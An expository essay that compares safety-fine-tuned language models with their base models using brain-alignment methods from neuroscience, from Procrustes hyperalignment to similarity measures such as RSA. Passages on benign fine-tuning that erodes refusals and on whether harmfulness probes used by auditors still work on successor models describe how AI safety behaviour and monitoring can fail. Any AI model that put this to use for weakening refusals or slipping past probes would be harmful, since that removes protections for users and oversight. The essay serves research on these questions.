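# Measuring what safety fine-tuning changes inside a language model with methods for aligning brains

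## The question and the two systems being compared

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a language model so that it refuses harmful requests or acts on values they have chosen. The effect on behaviour is easy to see, because the model declines when asked how to rob a bank, but the effect inside the model is harder to determine. Training may have changed how the model represents many requests, including harmless ones. Or it may have left those representations nearly unchanged and added something small that turns one of them into a refusal.

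Neuroscientists have a problem that seems similar, since two people who see the same pictures encode much the same information in fine-grained patterns of activity that differ from brain to brain. Cross-subject alignment fits maps that bring the two sets of patterns into correspondence. Hyperalignment, the best-known family of such methods, maps every brain into one common space, where researchers can study what still differs. A language model before and after safety fine-tuning also yields two sets of responses to the same inputs, so the methods are at least worth trying. No published study seems to have applied full hyperalignment to a population of base and safety-trained models, so the existing evidence comes from related methods. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes aligning one individual's brain with another's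 from measuring how well language models predict brain activity.

### Inside a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most models. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

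Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the result is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged axes. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate of an activation therefore has no special meaning of its own. Information lies in directions through the space and in the distances among activations for different inputs, and the pattern of those distances is the model's representational geometry.

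A base model has been through only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If it is given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because its training text contains both.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in several stages, together called post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, describes a common sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning.

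Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. Developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a good response y, then adjust the model's parameters to minimize −Σ log p(y | x), summed over the pairs. This makes the responses in the data, and others like them, more probable. For safety, some of the prompts ask for something harmful, and the paired responses decline.

Preference optimization trains a model on prompts that each come with a chosen answer and a rejected one. A method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, builds these pairs from the model's own answers. The researchers sample several answers to each harmful prompt, and when these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen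 answer.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer the model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model that developers have fitted to human comparisons of answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward, both in its own training method and in a reinforcement learning run for comparison. If the model answers directly, a judge grades its response to a harmful request from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the reward is (5 − grade)/4. For a harmless request, the grade measures helpfulness, and the reward is (grade − 1)/4. A refusal gets a reward of 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, so refusing every request does not maximize the reward.

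Latif and colleagues also tested released versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose again with preference optimization, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. In this model, supervised fine-tuning, which trains by imitation, accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The 39.0% includes only answers that give substantive help, so a base model that rambles scores as safe without having refused anything.

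### Reshaping and gating

The reshaping hypothesis is that safety fine-tuning changes the representational geometry of many inputs. The gating hypothesis is that fine-tuning leaves most of that geometry intact and adds a small mechanism that switches the output based on a signal the model already represents, such as harmfulness.

Suppose one person asks a model how to open a bank account and another asks how to rob a bank. The base model's activations for the two requests are probably fairly close together, since both concern banks. They also differ somewhat along a direction that tracks harmfulness, because distinguishing crime from routine banking helps the model predict pretraining text.

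If reshaping is right, training redraws this map. The robbery request moves away from its neighbours about banks and towards requests for poisons and malware, and the model refuses it because of this new position. The account request moves as well, perhaps towards the many other requests the model should help with. By the middle layers the two lie far apart, and so do thousands of other pairs, including pairs with no harmful request.

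If the gating account is right, the model represents both requests about as the base model did. A small component in the middle layers responds to the harmfulness direction. The account request has almost nothing along that direction, so the component adds almost nothing to the residual stream and the model answers normally. The robbery request has a lot, so the component adds a vector that later layers turn into "I can't help with that." *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports circuits of roughly this kind in three models of modest size. In these circuits, an attention head in an intermediate layer starts the process, and later heads strengthen the signal towards refusal. Frank stresses that the gate cannot produce a refusal without the later heads, so it is not the single switch that the word suggests.

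Both explanations predict the same two answers, so a refusal benchmark cannot distinguish them. Subtler behavioural evidence can also be ambiguous. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, found that refusals of sensitive questions rise through post-training while the accuracy of the remaining answers does not fall, and it interprets this as consistent with gating. But a model that refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong would show the same pattern, whatever had happened to its representations.

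Looking inside the model helps distinguish the hypotheses, although they differ there partly in degree. The next token depends on the activations in the last layer, so a model that refuses a request its parent complied with must have different activations by that layer. The hypotheses differ on how many inputs produce changed activations after training, and on how early in the network the changes appear.

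Several intermediate cases fit neither hypothesis neatly. They concern features, meaning directions in activation space that track some property of the input.

- **A new feature.** Training could create a direction with no counterpart in the base model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, have a possible example. They trained three base models on safety data with written-out reasoning, and refusal came to rest on a different internal computation from the one that plain imitation or preference optimization produced. This is direct evidence of a new computation and only indirect evidence of a new feature.
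- **A rescaled old feature.** The same property could push activations further along the same direction. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites the case of a model's representation of whether it is undergoing an evaluation, which is present in the base model and grows stronger during supervised fine-tuning.
- **An old feature connected to a new output.** Laubrock tested whether models can judge the truth of statements with and without a "not" in them. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, decoded the truth almost perfectly in every model. The answers of several base models made no use of it, and post-training repaired them. Even here the separation was not clean: in one of the four models that Laubrock traced, the representation of the statement itself contributed strongly to the repair in the earlier layers.

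Connecting an old feature to a new output is gating in the strict sense. Rescaling stretches the geometry along one axis without rearranging the rest. A new feature that responds only to a few dangerous topics would leave nearly all other distances alone, so it could fit under either heading. A model can also treat different properties differently. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction for truthfulness was highly similar before and after post-training, but the direction for refusal changed. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) still class the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing representations as a hypothesis tied to particular models and interventions, which seems fair.

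### Why the answer matters

Companies often customise a chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data are innocent. If the model has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, it has to learn it again. A smaller repair may be enough if only the link from that distinction to refusal has weakened, but the safety behaviour would then also be easy to lose, because a small change could remove it.

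Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses one of their requests, which is about robbing a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 ordinary instructions, it starts to plan the robbery, but after the same amount of training on school mathematics, it still refuses. The researchers fitted linear probes for harmfulness on eight chat models, then applied the frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had before fine-tuning in all 138, including versions that complied with most harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template (the markers that hand the turn from user to model), the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of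 the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

This is what we would expect from gating, and it suggests that the link to refusal is the fragile part, but it isn't proof. The activations at the end of the request did move in the weakened models, by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, although the probe still worked. A probe also shows what information is present, which may differ from what the model uses. Cao and colleagues started with models that had already had safety training, so they observed its loss but not its installation.

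The answer also matters to anyone who monitors models with probes. An auditor who has trained a harmfulness probe on a base model would like to keep using it when the developer releases a successor. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained such probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one tuned as a chat assistant and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between base model and successor. Yet the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

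We would not expect the rotation under pure gating, or the probe to keep working under thorough reshaping. In the models trained on reasoning, directions unrelated to safety rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation may be general drift. The probes also partly detect alarming language. On a separate test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

### Inherited coordinates

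The analogy with brains fails in one important respect, because no neuron in one person's brain has a counterpart that a researcher could look up in another's. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hyperalignment* that brains share information content, but that the local features carrying it vary from person to person. Researchers therefore can't make a fine-grained comparison of two brains without fitting a map between them.

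Separately pretrained networks have the same problem. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) calls comparing them directly ill-defined until both are in a common coordinate system. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) shows that models with similar geometry have activations that barely match coordinate by coordinate until a fitted rotation aligns them.

A fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of its parent, and training then shifts the parameters. Each coordinate of the residual stream, such as coordinate 1,204, should still play roughly the same role in the child as in the parent. Training could in principle rotate the whole residual stream, but Elhage and colleagues' argument implies that the rotated model would behave identically, so the training objective does not favor rotation. A researcher can therefore use identity comparison, which means running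 the same text through both models and subtracting one activation from the other without fitting a map between them.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained a small Gemma model on 2,000 safety examples and compared its activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. The similarity was 0.998 in an early layer and 0.980 in a late one. Chopra started from a model that already followed instructions, so the difference from a true base model may well be larger. Tsatsos found similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 after the heavy training on reasoning, and at least 0.9998 in some models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

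A comparison can still be unfair when the two models share coordinates, because a safety-trained model normally runs inside a chat template that its parent never saw. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) found that this formatting alone made the change appear to involve two to four times as many independent directions.

A fitted map is therefore necessary for comparing brains but optional for comparing a parent and its child, where using one needs a justification. It can also hide part of what training changed. Classical hyperalignment uses a Procrustes rotation, which rotates, and if necessary reflects, one set of paired vectors to bring it as close as possible to another. This removes any difference between the sets that is itself a rotation or reflection. Between two brains, such a difference reflects how each happens to lay out the same information,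 so little is lost by removing it. Between parent and child, it may be part of what training did, because later layers still take their input along the inherited axes. If the activations at layer 15 are rotated and layer 16 is left unchanged, the output can change. If Tsatsos had first rotated the models into agreement, some of those 17° to 35° could have disappeared.

Comparing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, requires a fitted map because they share no coordinates. Within a family, a map fitted on some inputs should at least match the two models better on new inputs than no map does. Even then, the map may improve the match by absorbing some of the change the researcher set out to measure.

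## How neuroscience aligns different brains and studies what still differs

Most research on cross-subject alignment uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes two or three millimetres wide, and records a value for each at least every few seconds. Researchers often map these values onto the vertices, or points, of a mesh covering the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. One voxel contains a great many neurons, so even the "fine-grained" patterns in this literature are blurred compared with a language model's activations, which researchers can read exactly.

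### What anatomical alignment loses

Researchers usually compare brains by matching their shapes. Software stretches each person's cortex until its folds line up with a template, and researchers then treat a given point on the template as the same place in everybody. The stretching is smooth, so neighbouring points stay neighbours. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* calls this kind of matching "diffeomorphic" and describes functional alignment as an additional step without that constraint.

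Shape matching works fairly well for large structures. Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture*, give the example of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. The average response of a large patch there is enough to tell whether someone is looking at a face or a house, and small errors of position have little effect on that average. Telling one face from another requires the pattern of differences between nearby voxels, which varies between people. The same anatomical point may respond most to one kind of picture in one person and to another kind in the next, so averaging their data cancels the pattern. Many researchers smooth their data across neighbouring voxels to make such mismatches harmless, but smoothing also removes the fine pattern.

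A more accurate shape match would not solve this. Haxby and colleagues propose that each voxel's response is a mixture of response profiles that everyone shares, in proportions that differ from person to person. Stretching the cortex moves voxels without changing the mixture in each one.

### Fitting the rotation

Hyperalignment normally starts with brain scans of people watching the same film. For each person i, the researcher arranges the data in a matrix Bᵢ with one row per time point and one column per voxel. Row 500 holds the response to the same moment of the film in every matrix, but the voxels in column 500 don't correspond across people. Each row is a point in a space with one dimension per voxel, so a person's responses to the film form a path through that space. If two people's paths have nearly the same shape but lie at different angles, a rotation will bring them close together.

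Suppose a region has only two voxels. In one person, they respond to a face, a house and a dog with (3, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1). In another person, the responses are (0, 3), (2, 0) and (1, 2). The two people's responses differ at each voxel, but the distance between face and house is √13 in both, and the other two distances also match, so the representational geometry is identical. Swapping the axes, which is a reflection, makes the second set of responses match the first. In real data, each new axis is a weighted sum of many voxels.

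For two people, the Procrustes rotation is the matrix R that minimizes ‖B₁R − B₂‖², the sum of squared differences over all entries, subject to RᵀR = I. That condition restricts R to rotations and reflections, which leave every distance between rows unchanged. The quantity expands to

‖B₁‖² + ‖B₂‖² − 2 tr(RᵀB₁ᵀB₂).

R doesn't affect the first two terms, so the best R maximizes the last one, the overlap between the rotated data and the target. *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* (Andreella, Finos and Lindquist, 2022) gives the standard solution. The singular value decomposition of B₁ᵀB₂ is UΣVᵀ, and the best R is UVᵀ. Each column of U is a direction in the first brain, and the matching column of V is the direction in the second brain that varies with it over the film. R maps each column of U onto the matching column of V.

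With a whole group, the aim is to find one rotation per person that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖²,

where M is the mean of all the rotated matrices BᵢRᵢ. Since M depends on the rotations and the rotations depend on M, there is no one-step formula. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* sets out the usual procedure. One person, chosen arbitrarily, serves as the first reference, and the algorithm rotates a second person's data onto it. It averages the two, rotates a third person onto the average, and continues until everyone has contributed to an intermediate template. On a second pass it aligns everybody afresh to that template. The mean of the results is the final M, and its axes define the common space.

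The last step is to apply the fitted rotations to held-out data. A rotation of 1,000 voxels has almost half a million free parameters, enough to fit a good deal of noise, so close agreement on the fitting data is weak evidence of a good alignment. In the same study, participants watched a nature documentary in four runs, and the researchers fitted the rotations on three runs and tested them on the fourth. The difference that remains for person i is BᵢRᵢ − M, computed on the held-out run.

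That difference does not always appear where the two people really differ. If only the second person's response to the dog changes in the two-voxel region, from (1, 2) to (2, 2), the true discrepancy is 1 for the dog and 0 for the face and house. But swapping the axes is no longer the best fit. The Procrustes solution tilts about 6° away from the swap, which lowers the total squared error but leaves discrepancies of 0.80 for the dog, 0.31 for the face and 0.21 for the house. A difference confined to one input thus leaks into the other two. With thousands of time points, a few unusual responses hardly tilt the rotation. A researcher looking for the effect of safety fine-tuning could reduce the leakage further by fitting the map on harmless text and applying it to harmful requests.

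### What the variants relax

A single rotation of the whole cortex could mix visual voxels with motor ones, and it would need matrices as wide as the number of voxels. Searchlight hyperalignment restricts the mixing by fitting a separate rotation in each of many small, overlapping discs of cortex, then adding these rotations into one large matrix. Haxby and colleagues describe the result as mostly orthogonal locally but not globally. Information can therefore move a short distance into or out of an area, which helps when the same function sits in slightly different places in different brains, but the matrix no longer preserves the area's geometry exactly.

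Connectivity hyperalignment does not require a shared stimulus. Each row of the data matrix represents a connectivity target instead of a moment in a film, and each entry is the correlation between a voxel's activity over time and the target's. Because the targets are the same for every brain, researchers can align people who watched different films or who rested in the scanner. *Hybrid hyperalignment* (2021) derives one common space from both responses to the film and connectivity.

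The shared response model, which Haxby and colleagues credit to Chen and colleagues (2015), reduces the number of dimensions. Each person's map has one row per voxel and only k columns, with k fixed in advance. The reduction distorts each person's geometry somewhat, but it also discards dimensions that carry mostly noise, and classification across people often improves. However, a small set of shared dimensions is likely to omit properties peculiar to a few individuals, which is a drawback when studying the differences that remain after alignment.

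Optimal transport does not require the map between brains to be a rotation. It reassigns activity from one brain's voxels to another's in the way that minimizes a total penalty, which rises with the dissimilarity of the voxels' responses. Ridge hyperalignment also drops the rotation requirement, and fits an ordinary linear map with a penalty on large weights. As Feilong Lab's *Hyperalignment and the INT model* explains, such a map can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it, so it captures differences in geometry that a rotation would miss.

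The Individualized Neural Tuning (INT) model (Feilong, Nastase and colleagues, 2023) builds on ridge hyperalignment. It fits a map from the common template to each person's brain, then factors the predicted responses into S × Tᵢ. The matrix S describes the film as a set of response profiles over time and is the same for everyone. The matrix Tᵢ is specific to person i and records how strongly each vertex follows each profile. A new film changes S but should not change Tᵢ, so the model can use Tᵢ to predict that person's responses to stimuli they have not seen in the scanner.

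Andreella and colleagues address a different weakness: the group problem has no unique solution. Applying the same further rotation to every person's aligned data also rotates M and leaves the objective unchanged. The sequential algorithm's solution depends on the order in which people enter it, so m people have m! possible solutions. Their ProMises model adds a preference for mixing voxels that lie close together. It replaces BᵢᵀM in the decomposition with BᵢᵀM + kF, where each entry of F is exp(−d) for two voxels at distance d, and k sets the strength of the preference. This makes the solution unique, and researchers can interpret it on a map of the brain.

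The ambiguity matters more for interpreting individual axes than for accuracy. When Andreella and colleagues shuffled the order of participants 100 times, the variance of classification accuracy in three visual regions was at most 0.0002, a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. In two of those regions, ordinary hyperalignment with its best order was more accurate than ProMises. The preference for nearby voxels has no obvious counterpart in a language model, since coordinate 1,204 of the residual stream is no closer to 1,205 than to 7.

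### Tests on held-out data

A common test takes one person's brain response to a short film segment and looks for the best match among the other people's responses to every segment. Chance accuracy is below 0.1% because there are more than a thousand segments. Haxby and colleagues report an average accuracy of 1.0% with anatomical alignment alone, 10.4% with connectivity hyperalignment, and 13.7% with response hyperalignment, the ordinary version fitted on film responses. These accuracies are low partly because each test uses one small area of cortex.

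The maps also increased the similarity between people's data on measures they were not fitted to match. A voxel's connectivity profile lists its correlations with activity elsewhere in the brain. After response hyperalignment, the average correlation between different people's profiles rose from 0.15 to 0.58. Connectivity hyperalignment, which fits these profiles directly, reached 0.67. Agreement between people's representational geometries also rose, from 0.21 to 0.32. A rotation within a fixed area cannot cause this increase, because it leaves the distances between response patterns unchanged. Haxby and colleagues attribute the gain to searchlight hyperalignment bringing in matching information from just outside each area, which suggests that the same anatomical area contains rather different information in different people.

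Much of this evidence comes from the group that invented the method. Andreella and colleagues, a separate group, reanalysed recordings of 31 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and found that ProMises was roughly twice as accurate as anatomical alignment in three visual regions. In whole-brain recordings of people looking at eight kinds of pictures, accuracy rose from 0.4 to 0.6. They also cite a benchmark of five alignment methods by Bazeille and colleagues (2021), in which the shared response model and optimal transport outperformed both hyperalignment and searchlight hyperalignment within single regions. The benchmark measured how well a classifier trained on some people decoded another person's data. A method can do well on this test by discarding individual differences, so the benchmark's ranking may not hold for studying those differences.

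In a more practical test, Feilong and colleagues used the INT model to map the face-responsive areas of a person's brain. Researchers normally locate these areas with dedicated scans, four runs in these experiments. The model instead predicted each person's map from their film data and other people's dedicated scans. Predicted and measured maps correlated at 0.62 in one dataset and 0.72 in another. Maps from four repeat runs would be expected to correlate with the originals at about 0.61 and 0.76, so the prediction was nearly as good as scanning the person again.

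### Why films work better than narrow experiments

Alignment maps fitted on films carry over to unrelated experiments. Haxby and colleagues report that after they aligned brains using a film, a classifier trained on other people's responses to still pictures did at least as well on a new person as one trained on that person's own data. Maps fitted on a controlled experiment with a few kinds of picture may work for that experiment but generalize poorly.

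Average responses to seven kinds of picture span at most seven dimensions, however many voxels the region has. The Procrustes fit can determine how to rotate those dimensions, but the data don't constrain the rest of the rotation, which is arbitrary or fitted to noise. If a later experiment produces responses in the other dimensions, the map will scramble them. Responses to an hour of film cover far more of the space. In the ventral temporal cortex, which handles much of object recognition, Haxby and colleagues needed about 35 dimensions to capture the information in people's responses to such a film.

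Narrow experiments also mislead researchers about which dimensions matter. The contrast between animate and inanimate things accounted for more than half the variance in responses to still pictures of animals and objects, but only 6% in responses to a film. Similarly, researchers who fit a map for language models on a few hundred harmful and harmless requests could find that harmfulness dominates and wrongly conclude that it organizes the whole representation.

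The amount of data also matters, and how much is needed depends on the method. In the forum thread *Minimal data for a reasonable hyperalignment or shared response model*, a researcher who had tested optimal transport advised that five minutes of data is probably too little, because the fit starts to pair voxels that are far apart. Feilong and colleagues got good results from the INT model on many benchmarks with 10 to 20 minutes of data.

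*Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* found, in three datasets, that links between people's neural similarity and their behaviour mostly depended on which film they had watched. Only a few brain regions showed links that were consistent across films. All the films were short, and longer ones may give more consistent results. Still, a difference between individuals that appears with one set of inputs, even a rich film, needs to be checked with another.

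### What still differs between people

Good alignment makes people's brains look more alike. This could be a problem for researchers who study how people differ, because the remaining differences might be mostly measurement noise. Feilong and colleagues tested this in 2018 by checking whether those differences repeat.

They built a common space from 11 people and used the first half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to align 20 others to it. They then divided the second half into two parts. For each small area of cortex, they computed how similar every pair of the 20 participants was in each part, which gives 190 numbers per part. The correlation between the two sets measures how reliable the differences left after alignment are, and it would be near zero if those differences were noise.

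Average reliability was 0.540 with anatomical alignment and 0.693 with hyperalignment. Nearly all of the gain came from fine detail. When Feilong and colleagues reduced each area to its average response, hyperalignment raised reliability only from 0.496 to 0.528. When they removed that average and kept only the pattern around it, hyperalignment raised reliability from 0.415 to 0.660. So hyperalignment made the differences both smaller and more repeatable.

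Their explanation is that misalignment produces spurious differences that change with the film. Suppose that the voxel at one anatomical point responds to faces in one person and to cars in another. If a scene shows faces and cars together, the two voxels respond alike, and if it alternates between them, the responses look very different. We learn little from either result about how the two people differ in general. Matching voxels by function reduces this source of variation, so the remaining differences depend less on the choice of scene.

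Hyperalignment also changed which people resembled each other. Pairwise similarities before and after it correlated at only 0.419. Different measures of individual differences also agreed better after hyperalignment, with the correlation between differences in connectivity and differences in representational geometry rising from 0.077 under anatomical alignment to 0.415. The sample is small, at twenty people, and all the data come from one film. Still, if the remaining differences were an artefact of the fitting, it would be odd for separate measures from separate parts of the film to converge on the same pairs of people.

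Repeatable differences could still be trivial. For example, blood vessels affect the fMRI signal and differ between people in stable ways. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* (Feilong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the leftover differences are related to anything measured outside the scanner. It used data on 876 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Each person had taken ten cognitive tests, which the researchers used to compute a single score for general intelligence, the factor common to all ten.

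The researchers divided the cortex into 360 regions and analyzed each one separately. They measured a region's fine-grained connectivity by correlating every vertex in it with every vertex in the cortex, then subtracting the mean correlation for each pair of regions. This gave 9.8 million numbers for an average region. The region's coarse connectivity was just the 360 means. A regression then predicted each person's intelligence score from the connectivity of one region. The researchers tested it by leaving out one family at a time, training on everyone else, and predicting the left-out family's scores.

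The table gives the share of variance in intelligence that these predictions accounted for, averaged over the 360 regions.

| Connectivity used for prediction | Scans during tasks | Scans at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained, with hyperalignment | 27.3% | 19.8% |
| Fine-grained, without hyperalignment | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| Coarse | 14.9% | 8.1% |

For the task scans, hyperalignment improved the fine-grained prediction in all 360 regions. An average of 27.3% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between predicted and actual scores, which is high for predictions from brain scans. The regional figures cannot be added together because regions carry overlapping information.

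The gain is hard to dismiss because the researchers used a pure rotation within each region, with no searchlight and no rescaling, which left the geometry of each person's data unchanged. Hyperalignment therefore could not have imported information from neighbouring regions or filtered out noise. It could only re-express each person's data in shared coordinates, so that a regression trained on other people could use it. The researchers also fitted the rotations without using intelligence scores. The gain was larger in regions where people's layouts differed more (r = 0.435 for the task scans), which is where misalignment should have reduced prediction accuracy most.

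The best reason to treat a leftover difference as signal is that it repeats in new data and predicts something the alignment procedure had no access to. A comparable study of language models would align many base and safety-trained models on ordinary text, check that their leftover differences repeat on new text, and then try to predict how often each model refuses harmful requests. It would need a lot of models; Feilong and colleagues had 876 people. Related models would also have to be grouped as families, since a regression fitted to one fine-tuned Llama might predict another's refusal rate only because the two are related.

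### What prediction leaves open about cause

The study was observational, so it doesn't show that fine-grained connectivity makes people intelligent, although the phrase "neural basis" in the title suggests this. Scans taken during tasks predicted intelligence better than scans taken at rest, possibly because people who are good at the tasks were doing something different while solving them. In that case, ability would be affecting the measured connectivity. Education or health could also affect both the scans and the intelligence scores.

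The researchers tested one such confound, movement in the scanner. People who moved more tended to score lower (r = −0.29), and movement distorts connectivity, so a regression might have predicted intelligence by detecting movement. Removing everything in the connectivity data that varied with movement lowered the hyperaligned task prediction by 2.7 percentage points more than removing a random variable equally correlated with intelligence, so movement explains a small part of the result. Leaving out whole families also prevents the regression from using similarities between relatives, but it does not separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing.

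To establish cause, a researcher would have to change someone's fine-grained connectivity and measure the effect on their test scores, but nobody can alter a human brain that precisely. In a language model, a researcher can overwrite an activation and rerun the same input. Research on brain alignment offers little guidance on this step, because neuroscientists could rarely intervene this way.

### Differences that end up in the map

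Rᵢ captures the differences in layout that a rotation removes, and these differences are not noise. *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* uses a pair of twins and an unrelated person to illustrate how they can mislead. All three have the same responses to a film in a given region, but the unrelated person's occur at different points on the cortex, so only the twins' responses look alike. Earlier work had found that genes influence this layout, and the study used hyperalignment to separate inherited layout from inherited processing.

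More flexible maps absorb more of the differences between people. A ridge map can stretch one axis and shrink another, so it can reproduce the pattern of a brain that exaggerates the distinction between faces and houses, and that person may then show no leftover difference. Researchers who use the INT model accept this and study the map itself. In one dataset, two estimates of the same person's tuning matrix Tᵢ, from separate parts of a film, correlated at 0.798 on average, compared with 0.542 for estimates from different people. Matching each matrix to its nearest neighbour identified every participant correctly. But Tᵢ combines differences in layout with differences in geometry, so we cannot tell from this result which of them made people distinctive.

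A linear map from a base model to its safety-trained descendant can therefore hide more of what training changed than a rotation can. If fine-tuning doubled the length of activations along a harmfulness direction, most of that change would remain after alignment with a rotation, but a linear map could absorb it entirely. A researcher who uses a flexible map should also report how far it is from the identity map, which leaves activations unchanged.

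### Whose common space

The template M is an average, so results depend on who is included in it. In *Boosting hyperalignment performance with age-specific templates*, Zhang, Gobbini and colleagues aligned older and younger adults to templates built from each age group. Similarity between older participants, measured as a transformed correlation, averaged 0.690 with the older template and 0.670 with the younger one. For younger participants, it averaged 0.857 with the younger template and 0.834 with the older one. The drop with a mismatched template was small but very consistent. If researchers built a common space mostly from base models, safety-trained models might fit it slightly worse for the same reason, and some of their leftover difference would reflect the template's make-up. Including equal numbers of both kinds of model would help, as would repeating the analysis with each group's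 own template.

Recent work applies the method across species, where brains differ much more. Situational Intelligence's summary of *Hyperalignment Reveals Shared Information in Idiosyncratic Fine-Grained Movie fMRI Patterns in Macaques* (2026) describes improved agreement among 12 rhesus monkeys watching films, so the method does not seem to depend on anything specific to human brains. Duyck, Braunlich and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Cross-Species Common Space Approach to Relate Macaque and Human Retinotopic Cortex*, put 3 monkeys and 9 humans who had watched the same videos into one common space. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* matches electrical recordings from monkeys to human fMRI. It pairs two face-selective areas in the macaque with two in humans using only responses to natural scenes, and the pairing agrees with their anatomical order.

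Braunlich, Duyck and colleagues (2026), in *Translating functional brain activity between humans and monkeys*, found that visual areas in humans and macaques follow broadly the same hierarchy, from early areas that respond to simple features to later ones that respond to complex content. But the higher areas in macaques systematically shared more information with lower areas in humans than a level-by-level match would predict, most clearly during films. Comparing each of these macaque areas only with its nominal human counterpart would have shown a poor match, without revealing that much of the unmatched information was present at another level of the human hierarchy.

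## What each measure can and cannot detect, with a worked example

To compare a base model with its safety-tuned version, a researcher runs the same n prompts through both and records the activations at one layer and token position. This gives a matrix X for the base model and a matrix Y for the tuned model, each with one row per prompt and one column per activation coordinate. A similarity measure reduces the two matrices to a single number. Every measure does not respond to some kinds of change, so the choice of measure limits what the comparison can detect.

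*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* sorts most measures into two families. Procrustes distance and linear regression fit a map from one system to the other and score the fit. RSA and CKA instead summarise how each system's responses to different inputs relate to one another, then compare the summaries. Identity comparison belongs to neither family.

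### Five measures

Researchers usually centre both matrices first by subtracting from each column its average over the prompts. In the formulas below, X and Y are already centred, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

Identity comparison uses ‖Y − X‖². Apart from the constant shifts that centring removes, it ignores nothing.

Procrustes distance is the leftover difference after the best rotation:

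min over R of ‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖⁎, with RᵀR = I.

The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Rotations and reflections do not change the measure. Many researchers first divide each matrix by its norm so that overall scale does not affect the measure either, but the example below omits that step.

A general linear map replaces R with any matrix B, and the leftover difference is the minimum of ‖XB − Y‖² over all B. This measure ignores stretching and shearing as well as rotation. It also depends on the direction of prediction, since it can be easy to predict the child from the base but impossible to do the reverse.

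Linear maps have a more basic problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many coordinates as inputs. Regression has the same problem, because with 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred prompts, a linear map can nearly always match the two models perfectly on those prompts, whatever training changed.

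RSA starts from the distances Dᵢⱼ between every pair of prompts i and j within each model. It then correlates the two lists:

RSA = ρ(Dᵢⱼ in the base model, Dᵢⱼ in the child), over all pairs i < j.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses the Spearman correlation for ρ, as is standard. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the distances, so this version of RSA cannot detect any change that leaves the order intact. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that RSA can be seen as an implicit common space, in which each input is described by its distances to the others. Unlike hyperalignment, though, RSA does not provide a map that a researcher could apply to a new activation.

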